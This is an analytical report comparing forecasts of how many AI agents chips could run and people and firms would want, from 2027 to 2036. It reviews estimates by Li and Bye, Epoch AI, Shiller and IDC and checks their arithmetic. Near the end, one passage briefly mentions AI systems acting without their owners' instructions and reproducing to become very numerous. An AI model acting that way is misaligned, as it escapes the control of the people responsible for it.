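*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its October 2026 estimate on high-bandwidth memory because memory is the bottleneck in chip production. Li and Bye took projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips they could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

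According to Stewart, the world's chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents using frontier models, the most capable ones available. Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least thirty times as many as with Claude Fable 5.

We can compare the hardware these numbers imply with Dean's forecast from 18 months earlier. If each chip runs 57.5 agents, as in the benchmark, 1.9 billion agents need about 33 million GB300s. Dean measured computing power in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that most companies were using in 2024, and rated the B200, a close relative of the GB300, at 2.5 of them. At that rate, 33 million GB300s equal roughly 83 million H100s. Dean forecast that 96 million H100-equivalents would be produced over the same three years. The two hardware forecasts are close, which suggests that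 most of the uncertainty is in how the chips will be used.

The headline numbers assume that every chip runs agents all the time. For a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers. If those chips were also busy only half the time, the formula would give:

33 million chips × 0.2 × 57.5 agents × 0.5 = 190 million agents

That is a tenth of the ceiling for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same reductions would leave 3 to 17 million agents on frontier models. Agents working inside AI companies would add to these totals, because the 20% covers only inference that earns revenue.

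The revenue calculation gives $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the leading developers' revenues kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The calculation seems to be based on Claude Fable 5. If so, each running agent would have to bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour around the clock. Prices will probably fall before then, and the calculation leaves out whether anyone will want so many agents.

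### From running agents to working hours

An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. So each agent supplies 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time weeks of work:

1.9 billion agents × 4.2 ≈ 8 billion full-time workers

For frontier models, the equivalent is about 140 million to 700 million workers. Stewart gives the upper end as 720 million, a difference due to rounding. Li and Bye compare this with the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. About 24 million agents running nonstop could match those workers' hours.

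Hours are a poor measure of work, though, partly because agents and people work at different speeds. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that people think at around 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. An agent writing 35 tokens a second produces them about four times as fast, but it may not finish a task sooner. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do a software task that took a person an hour. At 35 tokens a second, that would take between 48 minutes and 8 hours. At 180 tokens a second, it would take between 9 minutes and an hour and a half, but each chip could then serve far fewer agents.

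How many people's work an agent can match also depends on the task. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's chips could support 6.8 million "digital employees", which would produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. But the same agents are no faster than people at clicking through ordinary desktop software, and are sometimes slower. In one test of this kind of work, agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people to finish a task, though the best agents succeeded about as often.

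Employers also can't just give an agent an employee's job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those models are among the most capable available, but the figure of 8 billion workers is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

Adding agents may also bring diminishing returns. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. Many agents can answer different customers at the same time, but adding agents may not speed up one long project proportionally, because many of its steps have to wait for earlier ones.

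### Why other estimates differ

Some earlier estimates give the number of copies of a model that could run on the chips used to train it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made one for GPT-4. Its training took about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. Writing one token takes about 10¹² calculations, so those chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, that's enough for 300,000 copies.

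How many copies of later models could run depends on how much computing power each copy needs. Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data. Training would then need a hundred times the computing power but running a copy only ten times, so the number of copies would rise tenfold per generation, to 30 million for GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected efficiency gains to keep the computing power needed per copy roughly constant. The number of copies would then rise as fast as training compute, a hundredfold per generation in Davidson's example. Aschenbrenner suggested that the first human-level systems might amount to 100 million human-equivalents.

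Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 how many AI workers OpenAI alone could run. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based partly on OpenAI's chips and partly on the number of messages people sent to ChatGPT, and divided that by the number of tokens in one person's day of work. If one token of GPT-5's output equals one token of human thought, a day's work takes 240,000 tokens and OpenAI could run 80 million workers. If GPT-5 needs as many tokens as it used on hour-long software tasks, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

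Comparing chips with brains gives a much lower figure. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the 10²⁵ calculations a day that OpenAI had for inference would match only a little over 100,000 brains. This method depends on the brain's calculation rate, which neuroscientists don't know to within a factor of ten. It also assumes that a model needs as much computation as a brain to do the same task, and there's little reason to expect that.

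Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because it counts only the AI researchers run by one company. Dean expects the leading AI company to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents and to use 6% of them to run about a million copies of an AI researcher. But each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second, so together they would process as much text as 50 million people thinking around the clock.

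Dividing each total by the number of chips behind it separates the assumptions about hardware from the assumptions about agents:

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Result | Result per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025, by tokens | 480,000 | 7 million workers | 15 |
| Epoch AI, 2025, by brains | 480,000 | about 100,000 workers | 0.2 |
| Dean | about 1 million | 1 million very fast copies | 1 |
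| Li and Bye, frontier models | about 83 million | 30–170 million agents | 0.4–2 |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 83 million | 1.9 billion agents | 23 |

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for frontier models has about 170 times as many chips as its 2025 estimate, but only between a seventh and a fortieth as many workers or agents per chip. The units differ slightly but are close, since 19 trillion tokens a day would keep about 6 million sessions writing nonstop at 35 tokens a second. The drop probably reflects agents' longer contexts. The 2025 calculation relied on processor speed and assumed messages of about 4,000 tokens, and Epoch AI noted then that long contexts would run into memory bandwidth limits.

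Chips could support even more agents if each agent ran only part of the time. Shiller's "virtual friends" would each run for one hour in 28, so chips that can run 30 million sessions at once could support 840 million of them if people's conversations were spread evenly over time rather than concentrated in the evening.

### Extending the estimate to 2030

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2027, so a figure for 2030 requires a guess about three more years of growth. The most relevant measurement, in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, shows that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6 times. The rest of the growth came largely from newer chips, which run far more agents for the same computing power. Epoch AI expects this pace to slow. One likely reason is that the gain from replacing the H200 with the GB300 will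 fade as newer chips come to make up most of the total.

Growth in computing power has also slowed. Computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, but by 2.6 in the latest year, according to Epoch AI. Stewart reports that the amount added each quarter grew by a factor of about 6 in 2023 and has grown by 2.5 a year since 2024.

Growth could be slower if investors become less willing to fund AI. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips to $627 billion in 2027 and $796 billion in 2029, which is growth of only 13% a year (456X Semi-AI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*). If each dollar bought about a third more computing power every year, roughly what Dean expected for 2027, each year's shipments would be 1.5 times the last, and the total in use would grow by about 1.75 times a year. Most of the cut reflects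 lower prices rather than fewer chips, so this case may be a little too pessimistic.

The table applies these growth rates to the ceilings for the end of 2027:

| Growth per year | Increase over three years | Agents on frontier models, end of 2030 | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 times | 5.4 times | 160–910 million | 10 billion |
| 2.5 times | 16 times | 470 million–2.7 billion | 30 billion |
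| 4.6 times | 97 times | 2.9–17 billion | 185 billion |

These figures are still upper limits, because they assume every chip runs agents around the clock. They also assume that models stay the same as in 2026. Models that need less compute would raise the numbers, while larger models or longer contexts would lower them. Companies have so far used efficiency gains to build both larger models and ones that need less compute.

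The bottom row is very unlikely because of the electricity it would need. Dean forecast that AI data centres would need 62 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, and that the power needed for a given amount of computing would fall by about a fifth each year. If computing power grew 2.5 times a year after that, electricity use would double annually and reach about 500 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If the bottom row combined today's growth in computing power with further gains from better chips, it would need at least 1,350 gigawatts, which is Dean's figure for the entire generating capacity of the United States in 2027. Even the slow case would need about 170 gigawatts, nearly three times the 2027 forecast for AI data centres.

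Money is another obstacle. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI argues that a much faster buildout would require dramatic economic changes. Growth of around 2 times a year, between the first two rows of the table, looks more likely than 4.6 times.

Chips also have to be switched on before they can run agents. Li and Bye count hardware when its memory ships, and note that data-centre construction could delay its use. While capacity is growing 2.5 times a year, a six-month delay between shipping and use means that about 63% of shipped capacity is running at any moment, and a one-year delay means that 40% is. Delays matter less as growth slows, because the chips not yet in use are a smaller share of the total.

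### When demand for tokens grows faster than supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, for a model and context of fixed size, was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. Demand seemed to be growing much faster. The number of tokens Google processes and the estimated total for all providers had both risen about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near, if it hadn't already begun.

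How close demand is to the chips' capacity depends on the kind of use. All providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them input. At eight input tokens per output token, that's about 560 million output tokens a second, while the GB200 and GB300 chips alone could have produced 20 billion. If demand grows 10 times a year and supply 3.4 times, demand would take more than three years to catch up.

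Coding agents could need more tokens than the world's chips can supply. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly allowed some engineers $300 worth of tokens a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these employees, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the chips could supply 500 million a second. A shortage could therefore affect long-running agents years before it affects ordinary chatbot use.

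The evidence on demand is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens came from small, cheap models, and it's a big assumption that engineers everywhere will behave like those at Meta and Apple. By October, Li and Bye were also considering the opposite outcome, in which the supply of chips grows faster than the amount of paid work for agents, leaving a glut of agents.

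In a shortage, the number of agents running could rise even as access to the best models became scarcer. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive, which would push everyday users toward smaller ones. A chip can serve many more agents with a small model than with a large one.

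## How many AI agents people and firms will want

People and firms may want far fewer agents than the world's chips could run. Researchers estimate demand by listing possible uses for agents, such as companionship, personal assistance and office work. For each use, they estimate how many potential customers there are, when a good enough product will go on sale, how quickly customers will adopt it and how many agents each customer will have. They then add up the agents across all uses.

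Shiller applied this method to AI systems that resemble a person or an animal, and got a median estimate of about 5 million in 2030 and an upper estimate of more than 2 billion. Counting agents of every kind, the market research firm IDC forecasts in *Agent Adoption* (2025) that more than 1 billion will be in active use by 2029.

### What Shiller counts

Shiller, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, wanted to know how many AI systems might come to deserve moral consideration. Nobody can yet tell which systems, if any, are conscious, so he counted "digital minds", which he defined by observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn, change, and act in a complex physical or digital environment.

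A system doesn't need all five traits. Each trait gets 1 point if low, 2 if moderate and 3 if high. The "mindedness" score is the total divided by 15, then squared. A virtual friend gets 14 points, for a score of 0.87. An AI employee gets 9, for a score of 0.36, because it may do its job well without a personality or goals of its own.

This is a much narrower class than agents in general. A coding agent that fixes a bug and keeps no memory of it would hardly qualify, and Shiller points out that companies already use AI to write code and answer questions without creating digital minds. But a virtual pet can qualify even though it does no work.

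### The consumer model

For each use, Shiller's consumer model amounts to a multiplication:

digital minds in a given year = potential customers × share who have adopted × number per customer × share that are person-like

Shiller assumes that the number of potential customers grows at a steady rate. Adoption starts at a small share in the year a viable product appears, then grows every year until it reaches a maximum. Since nobody knows the right value for any of these inputs, Shiller gives each one a range. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value from every range and calculates the result, producing a spread of possible numbers for each year.

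His worked example is robot pets. He gives a 50% chance that no viable product ever appears, and otherwise expects one between about 2028 and 2032. He assumes that the potential customers are 5% to 25% of the world's pet owners, and that 0.25% to 2% of them buy in the first year. Adoption then changes by −10% to +150% a year, up to a ceiling of 10% to 30%. Four out of five buyers have one robot pet and the rest have two.

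Small differences in these inputs lead to large differences in adoption over time. With mid-range values, adoption starts at 0.7%, grows 70% a year and reaches a 20% ceiling in just over six years. If it instead starts at 0.25% and grows 10% a year, it is still below 2% after 20 years.

The published results for robot pets don't quite match these inputs. If half the runs produce no robot pets, the median should stay close to zero in every year, but it climbs to 104 million by 2050. The simulation probably used higher odds of success than the ones in the appendix.

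### Virtual friends

A virtual friend is an AI companion that remembers shared experiences and keeps the same personality across conversations. Shiller considers it one of the most likely uses in the near future, because today's language models seem able to play the role in principle. Leading AI companies don't appear to be trying to build one, but as models get cheaper, a smaller company could. Character.AI and Replika already offer companions and claim to have attracted millions of users. Shiller doesn't count most existing companions as digital minds, though, because they repeat themselves, lose track of the relationship or break character.

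The simulation gives these numbers of virtual friends:

| Year | Median | Mean | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 437,000 | 40 million | 320 million |
| 2035 | 6.6 million | 228 million | 1.9 billion |

The median estimate for 2030 is lower than the number of people who have already tried companion apps. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which products are good enough to count, as well as how many people want an AI friend. If one popular app greatly improved its memory, millions of existing companions might qualify within weeks.

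Shiller's figure of six active hours a week reflects how little time most people spend with their friends, and he sees no obvious reason for an AI friend to run when nobody is talking to it. Since each one runs for only one hour in 28, far fewer would be running at once:

437,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 16,000 running at once in 2030

6.6 million ÷ 28 ≈ 240,000 running at once in 2035

Even the upper estimate for 2030 would mean only about 11 million AI companions running at once. That number could be higher if computing became cheap enough for companies to keep companions running between conversations.

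### Adding up the uses

Shiller makes separate estimates for 16 uses, from tutors and nannies to military drones and replicas of the dead. These six are among the largest in 2035, by mean, and all are software rather than robots:

| Use | Median, 2030 | Median, 2035 | Mean, 2035 | 97.5th percentile, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 0 | 0 | 940 million | 8.5 billion |
| Game and role-play characters | 1.2 million | 28 million | 615 million | 5.6 billion |
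| Virtual assistants | 3 million | 204 million | 388 million | 1.9 billion |
| Virtual friends | 0.4 million | 6.6 million | 228 million | 1.9 billion |
| Virtual employees | 0 | 0 | 176 million | 1.3 billion |
| Virtual pets | 0 | 14 million | 62 million | 420 million |
| All 16 uses | 4.8 million | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20.1 billion |

The table leaves out virtual guides, such as AI tutors and therapists. Shiller's report gives them the same numbers as virtual assistants, including a mean of 388 million in 2035. This is probably a misprint, because subtracting the other uses from the total leaves a mean of only about 60 million guides.

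For 2030, the mean for all uses is 265 million, and the 97.5th percentiles sum to 2.26 billion, about 470 times the median.

Virtual assistants make up about four-fifths of the median estimate for 2035. They need no new robotics, a large share of people could use one, and developers are already working on them. But few people need more than one or two, so even the upper estimate is under 2 billion.

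Simulated people live in virtual worlds, where humans might watch them for entertainment or study them. More than half of the runs contain none, so the median is zero. The mean is large because a single world could hold millions of them, and they don't each need a customer to talk to. Similarly, a use with a 10% chance of reaching 10 billion and a 90% chance of zero would have a median of zero and a mean of 1 billion. AI employees also have a median of zero, because companies may automate office work with software that has no lasting identity.

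The gap is wider when counting only the systems running at any one time. Shiller assumes that simulated people and virtual employees run around the clock. At the mean estimates for 2035, all 940 million simulated people would be running at once, compared with about 8 million of the 228 million virtual friends.

Percentiles, unlike means, can't simply be added to get the same percentile of the total. Suppose ten uses each have an independent 30% chance of reaching 100 million agents and otherwise reach none. Each use has a median of zero, so the medians sum to zero. But there is a 97% chance that at least one use reaches 100 million, and the median total is 300 million. Shiller's median of 4.8 million for 2030 is probably too low for the same reason.

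The upper estimate has the opposite problem, because adding the 97.5th percentiles assumes every use does extremely well in the same run. That is very unlikely unless the uses rise and fall together. They might to some extent, since people who get used to an AI assistant may be more open to an AI friend. Means can be added whether or not the uses are linked, so the mean total of 265 million is the most arithmetically reliable of the three. But it is a poor guide to what will probably happen, because so much of it comes from unlikely outcomes.

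The figures in Shiller's report also vary. Its abstract suggests that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, while the table inside gives a median of 1.34 billion for that year.

The same method gives a rough figure for personal assistants of any kind, including those with no personality. In August 2026, 19% of American adults used AI at least six days a week, according to the Epoch AI polling described earlier. If the same share of the roughly 6.1 billion people who could use AI in 2030 wanted one assistant each, that would be about 1.2 billion assistants. At six active hours a week, about 41 million would be running at once. The weakest assumption is that people worldwide will use AI as often as Americans do within four years, although American use is also still growing.

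### IDC's forecast of a billion agents

IDC forecasts more than 1 billion agents in 2029, 40 times its figure for 2025, which must therefore have been about 25 million. If the number kept growing at that rate, about 2.5 times a year, it would reach 2.5 billion in 2030.

IDC calls its method the Agent Economics Adoption and Delivery Model. It covers four types of agent:

- In-application agents come inside software that a firm already uses.
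- Standalone agents are separate products that a technology company builds and operates.
- Custom-configured agents are ones that a firm sets up for its own needs with little or no programming.
- Bespoke agents are ones that developers build for a single firm.

Firms now choose agents mainly by how quickly and easily they can deploy them, according to the IDC presentation *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026). Perilli expects custom-configured and standalone agents to dominate by 2030. If so, much of the growth will come from agents that are very easy to create and to abandon.

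IDC's public accounts of the model give its results but not the number of firms, the adoption rates or the number of agents per firm behind them. They do give some other results for 2029, which allow a partial check:

| IDC's forecast for 2029 | Total | Per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 217 billion a day | 217 a day |
| "Tokens/calls" | 3.7 trillion a day | 3,700 a day |
| Cost of delivering tokens | $68 billion a year | $68 a year |

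The second row makes more sense as a count of calls, meaning requests to a model, than as a count of ordinary tokens. Each call can involve thousands of tokens. If the row counted tokens, it would work out at 17 per action, or about 13 words, and an agent usually has to read far more than that before it acts. Epoch AI's estimate for May 2026 is about 5 billion tokens a second across all providers, or more than 400 trillion a day. IDC's figure for every agent in the world three years later is less than 1% of that, so if IDC did mean tokens, actual use had overtaken its forecast within months.

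The cost suggests that most of these agents will do very little. Epoch AI's revenue calculation implied that an agent running on a frontier model would have to earn about $50 an hour at 2026 prices. At that rate, $68 a year would pay for about 80 minutes of work. Prices will fall a lot by 2029 and many agents will use cheaper models, but the typical agent in IDC's forecast still seems to be a small program that handles occasional tasks. If each of the 217 billion daily actions took ten seconds, only about 25 million agents would be running at once.

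IDC sells research, data and events to technology companies, and a high forecast helps to sell the research. The article with the forecast advises those companies that "the time to act is now". *IDC Highlights New AI Research at Directions 2026* (Whalen, 2026) announced new research programmes for sale in April 2026, including one on agent platforms. It also says agent deployments will reach "the billions" by 2029, which is vaguer and higher than the 1 billion that Perilli still uses. The forecast could still be right, but outsiders can't check its inputs.

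### How many firms run agents

Business surveys are another way to test the forecast. IDC reported in December 2025 that 40% of enterprises in the United States and 27% in China were using agents in real work rather than only testing them.

Because so many firms already use agents, new adopters can supply only a small part of a 40-fold increase. The share of American firms using agents can rise at most 2.5 times, from 40% to 100%. If it did, the average number of agents per firm using them would have to grow 16 times to make up the rest. Starting from China's 27%, that average would have to grow about 11 times.

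Growth like that is possible. Salesforce's customers more than doubled their number of agents in a year, and four doublings would be a 16-fold increase. IDC's forecast is roughly what would happen if every enterprise adopted agents and those with agents doubled their number each year until 2029. That seems plausible for the number of agents firms set up, because setting up another costs so little. It would be much more surprising if the amount of useful work agents do grew as fast.

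Adoption seems to have risen quickly since then. IDC surveyed about 1,000 firms in November 2025 and again in March 2026. In Perilli's figures, the share using agents in production across several business areas appears to have risen from 29% to 50%, while the share still evaluating or piloting them fell from 47% to 21%. With samples of this size, chance accounts for only a few points of these changes. Some of the change could still come from differences in which firms answered, or from software companies relabelling existing features as agents.

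Even the higher figure doesn't mean that agents do much of these firms' work. A month after the second survey, Whalen described most enterprise adoption as "early and uneven", and reported that 42% of organisations had trouble assessing what they gained from spending on AI. Many deployments also have few users, as *Measuring Agents in Production* showed.

Firms' plans also vary by department. In an IDC survey of 992 enterprises in December 2025, 60% were investing in agents for IT, 41% for operations and 39% for customer service, but only 13% for legal work, according to Perilli. Agents could still spread widely within firms that already have some. Legal departments may take longer because legal mistakes can be expensive.

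The number of agents per firm is harder to estimate. Firms in the March survey appear to have expected about 43 "agentic AI solutions" each by the end of 2026. If each solution were a single agent, a billion agents would require about 23 million firms. IDC's total therefore probably includes many agents within each solution, or many that employees set up for themselves.

### Overlapping, idle and multiplying agents

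Adding up the AI systems for each use counts a system more than once if it does several jobs. Shiller acknowledges that the same AI could be someone's therapist, secretary and friend, but doubts that this would change the results much. His figures support that doubt. If virtual assistants took over the jobs of all other digital minds, the median total for 2035 would fall by only about a fifth, from 253 million to 204 million. AI friends, whose role assistants could most easily absorb, make up only 9% of the mean total.

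Overlap could matter more for business agents. A firm that replaced its five specialised agents with one general agent would have 80% fewer agents and might do the same work. Better models make this easier, so the number of agents could fall as agents become more useful. But firms also have reasons to keep agents separate, such as preventing the one that answers customers from reading salary records.

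Both forecasts try to leave out idle agents. Shiller excludes systems that people never really use, and IDC describes its billion agents as "actively deployed". One of IDC's charts refers to active agents per day, which would exclude an agent that someone set up and then forgot. But surveys of what firms have deployed may include idle agents, so they are weak evidence for a forecast of active ones.

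Agents that start other agents would instead raise the number. The consumer model assigns each customer a number of products, so it doesn't count the extra agents when an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to fix an internet connection. Shiller notes that his model also doesn't capture AI systems that act without an owner's instructions, which might reproduce and become very numerous.

But copying doesn't necessarily raise the average number of agents running. One agent working for an hour and ten agents working for six minutes each both use one agent-hour. The average rises only if the copies do additional work, such as trying ten solutions to a problem and keeping the best. This extra work is more attractive when agents are cheap.

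The largest gap in the method is price. The consumer model has no separate input for it, so falling prices have an effect only through the assumed growth in adoption. This omission is reasonable for companions, because people have limited time to talk to them however cheap they become. It is less reasonable for research and planning, where a company could always test another drug candidate or compare another thousand designs. In an IDC survey of 2,296 technology buyers in June 2025, 38% expected agents to let them scale beyond their human workforce, according to Perilli.

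Shiller recognises that such uses have no clear upper limit, but his mean estimate for 2035 is only 7 million virtual researchers. He expects each to do ten years' worth of thinking in a year. If AI research pays for itself, companies could want many times that number, and the price and supply of chips would determine how many they run.

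## Why the forecasts differ and how earlier ones fared

Shiller's median for 2030 is about 5 million AI systems. IDC (2025) expects more than 1 billion agents in 2029, and a formula in *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* gives about 290 billion for 2030. The table compares these with the other main forecasts, including a 2024 projection by the data firm Statista, which appears in AltIndex's *Over 700 million People to Use AI Tools by 2030* (2024), and a forecast from the 339 experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

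| Forecaster | Date | What it counts | Target | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statista, via AltIndex | 2024 | People using AI tools | 2030 | 725 million | Yearly growth slightly above the past rate |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Weekly ChatGPT users | 2030 | 2.6 billion | Internal company forecast |
| HSBC | 2025 | ChatGPT users | 2030 | 3 billion | Assumption in a financial model |
| Murphy and colleagues | 2025 | Adults using AI as a companion daily | 2030 | 15% of adults | Median of expert forecasts |
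| Dean | 2025 | Copies of an AI researcher at one company | 2027 | 1 million | Share of the company's chips |
| IDC | 2025 | Actively deployed agents | 2029 | Over 1 billion | Adoption by type of agent |
| Shiller, demand | 2026 | Person-like AI systems | 2030 | 4.8 million (median) | Adoption, use by use |
| Shiller, supply | 2026 | Person-like AI systems | 2030 | 44–508 million | 0.01–0.1% of AI computing power |
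| Li and Bye | 2026 | Agents running at once | 2027 | 30 million–1.9 billion | Chips × agents per chip |
| *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* | 2025 | Agents, including microservices | 2036 | 2–5 trillion | Devices × agents per device |

### What separates the numbers

The widest gaps between forecasts come from how they define an AI system. IDC's forecast, extended to 2030, gives 2.5 billion agents, roughly 500 times Shiller's count of person-like systems. Including microservices and every program that runs a model makes that total more than 100 times larger.

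Even two forecasts from the same firm can be hard to reconcile. Yicai's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports* gives an IDC forecast of more than 350 million agents at Chinese firms by 2031. At 135% growth a year, that implies about 63 million in 2029, only 6% of IDC's world total. That share seems low for China, so the world total may include kinds of agent that the Chinese forecast leaves out. Yicai also reports that token use will grow more than 30-fold a year, which is almost certainly a mistake, because it would mean a 24-million-fold increase over five years.

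The choice of model matters nearly as much. Li and Bye's estimate is at least thirty times higher for DeepSeek V4 Pro than for Claude Fable 5. Shiller's supply estimate uses a much smaller model, Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. In his moderate case, 0.01% of the world's AI computing power runs 44 million digital minds, so all of it would run about 440 billion. By comparison, Li and Bye's figures, extended to 2030, give 10 to 30 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro in the two slower growth cases. Llama-2 7B would struggle to maintain a stable personality or act competently in a complex environment, so Shiller's supply figures are too high unless models of that size become far more capable.

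Shiller's two approaches also estimate capacity and demand separately. Even a ten-thousandth of the computing power could run nine times as many digital minds as his median forecast of demand, so he concludes that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit. Epoch AI does warn of a compute crunch, but its warning covers tokens of every kind, including the many that coding agents use. Unlike companions, which have to wait for their owners to talk to them, coding agents can be given work all night.

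### A billion deployed, tens of millions running

IDC counts agents that firms have deployed, and Li and Bye count agents running at the same moment. A billion of the former is compatible with tens of millions of the latter, because a week has 168 hours and most agents would be active for only a few of them:

average number running = deployed agents × active hours per week ÷ 168

| Active hours per week | Running at once, out of 1 billion |
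|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million |
| 4 | 24 million |
| 6 | 36 million |
| 40 | 238 million |
| 168 | 1 billion |

IDC's forecast of 217 actions per agent per day suggests which row applies. If each action took ten seconds, an agent would work for 36 minutes a day, or about four hours a week. If each action took a minute, an agent would work for 25 hours a week, and about 150 million agents would be running on average.

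Peaks would be higher. If all the agents did their four hours during the same 40-hour working week, about 105 million would run at once. Time zones would spread the load, though most offices in any one region would still be busy at the same time.

The chips available to paying customers by the end of 2027 could run only 3 to 17 million agents on frontier models, which is short of 25 million. The same chips could run 190 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. There would therefore easily be enough chips for a billion deployed agents if most used cheaper models.

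Perilli's figure of 3.7 trillion tokens a day would give a much lower number. Even at 20 tokens a second, the slowest speed at which Artificial Analysis tests agents, only about 2.1 million agents would be running, which is another sign that the figure refers to calls to a model.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Statista expected the number of people using AI tools to grow from 255 million in 2023 to 725 million in 2030. ChatGPT alone passed that number between August and October 2025, about five years early. According to AltIndex, the number of users worldwide had been growing by 50 to 60 million a year, and Statista expected it to grow by a little over 70 million a year from then on. ChatGPT added 200 million weekly users between the end of March and August 2025.

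The projection was furthest off outside the United States. Statista expected 75 million users in China in 2030, but the official survey counted 515 million in June 2025. Statista's figure for the United States, 241 million, equals nearly nine-tenths of the country's adults and may still prove too high. Statista expected a third of all users to be American, but Americans sent only about 13% of ChatGPT's prompts in mid-2025.

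OpenAI aimed to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but had about 840 million, 16% below its target. On 30 July 2026, Hess reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026) that it was still only about to reach 1 billion. The same percentage shortfall in 2030 would leave it with 2.2 billion users instead of the 2.6 billion it forecast. But a target is partly meant to motivate staff, so missing one is weak evidence about the company's forecasts.

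### Where the trillions come from

*When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* is by engineers at AMD, Ericsson, a semiconductor research group and two Canadian universities, who wanted to know where internet traffic might cause bottlenecks. With t as the number of years after 2026, their main formula is:

agents = (25 billion × 1.05^t) × (2 × 50^(t/10))

The expression in the left-hand brackets is the number of internet-connected devices, which grows 5% a year. The one on the right is the number of agents per device, which rises from 2 in 2026 to 100 in 2036. The formula gives 50 billion agents in 2026, 290 billion in 2030 and 4.1 trillion in 2036.

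Devices grow only 1.6-fold over the decade, so nearly all the growth comes from the assumed 100 agents per device. With 10 agents per device, the total for 2036 would be about 410 billion. The engineers cite three sources to support their range of 50 to 100 agents per device: a 2023 report on connected devices, an academic review of how companies adopt AI, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. None of these sources is likely to contain a forecast of agent numbers in 2036, and the engineers don't derive the multiplier themselves.

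They also fit two S-shaped curves, both with a ceiling of 5 trillion agents that they chose in advance. With their inputs, the logistic curve gives 1.8 trillion agents in 2036, which is below their forecast range. The printed formula for the other, a Gompertz curve, gives practically zero agents in 2026 instead of 50 billion. It seems to be missing a logarithm.

The engineers say they validated the model against industry data from 2015 to 2023. Such data can be used to test forecasts of devices and traffic, but are of little use for agents, which were rare then. Their traffic figures also conflict. They assume each agent uses 2 gigabytes a day, so 50 billion agents would use 100 exabytes a day (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Elsewhere they put all the world's traffic in 2026 at 0.5 to 1 exabyte a day, which could support at most 500 million such agents. The forecast of 2 to 5 trillion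 therefore has almost no evidence behind it, though it could come true if "agent" is defined broadly enough.

### What expert panels expect

Murphy and colleagues survey a panel of experts from industry, academia and policy every month. The panel's median forecasts for the share of US work hours assisted by AI were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a play-money prediction market, gives the wording of the survey question, which asked the experts to predict what a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study, would estimate for generative AI.

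The market's odds give some idea of how uncertain this is. Traders put only a 13% chance on a result between 15% and 20%, the range that contains the experts' median. They put a 31% chance on a lower result and a 57% chance on a higher one, if the answer "other" means above 50%. These odds deserve little weight because traders staked very little play money.

About 160 million Americans work an average of around 34 hours a week. If AI assisted with 18% of those hours, and one session ran throughout each assisted hour, about 6 million sessions would be running at once. Agents that work unattended would add to this, but the survey question doesn't cover them.

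The companionship question asked what share of adults would report using AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship. The median forecast was 15%, compared with 6% when the forecasts were made. Fifteen percent of American adults alone would be about 40 million people, about 90 times Shiller's median of 437,000 virtual friends worldwide. Much of the difference must come from definitions, because someone who asks ChatGPT for comfort would count in the survey even if the chatbot had no lasting personality.

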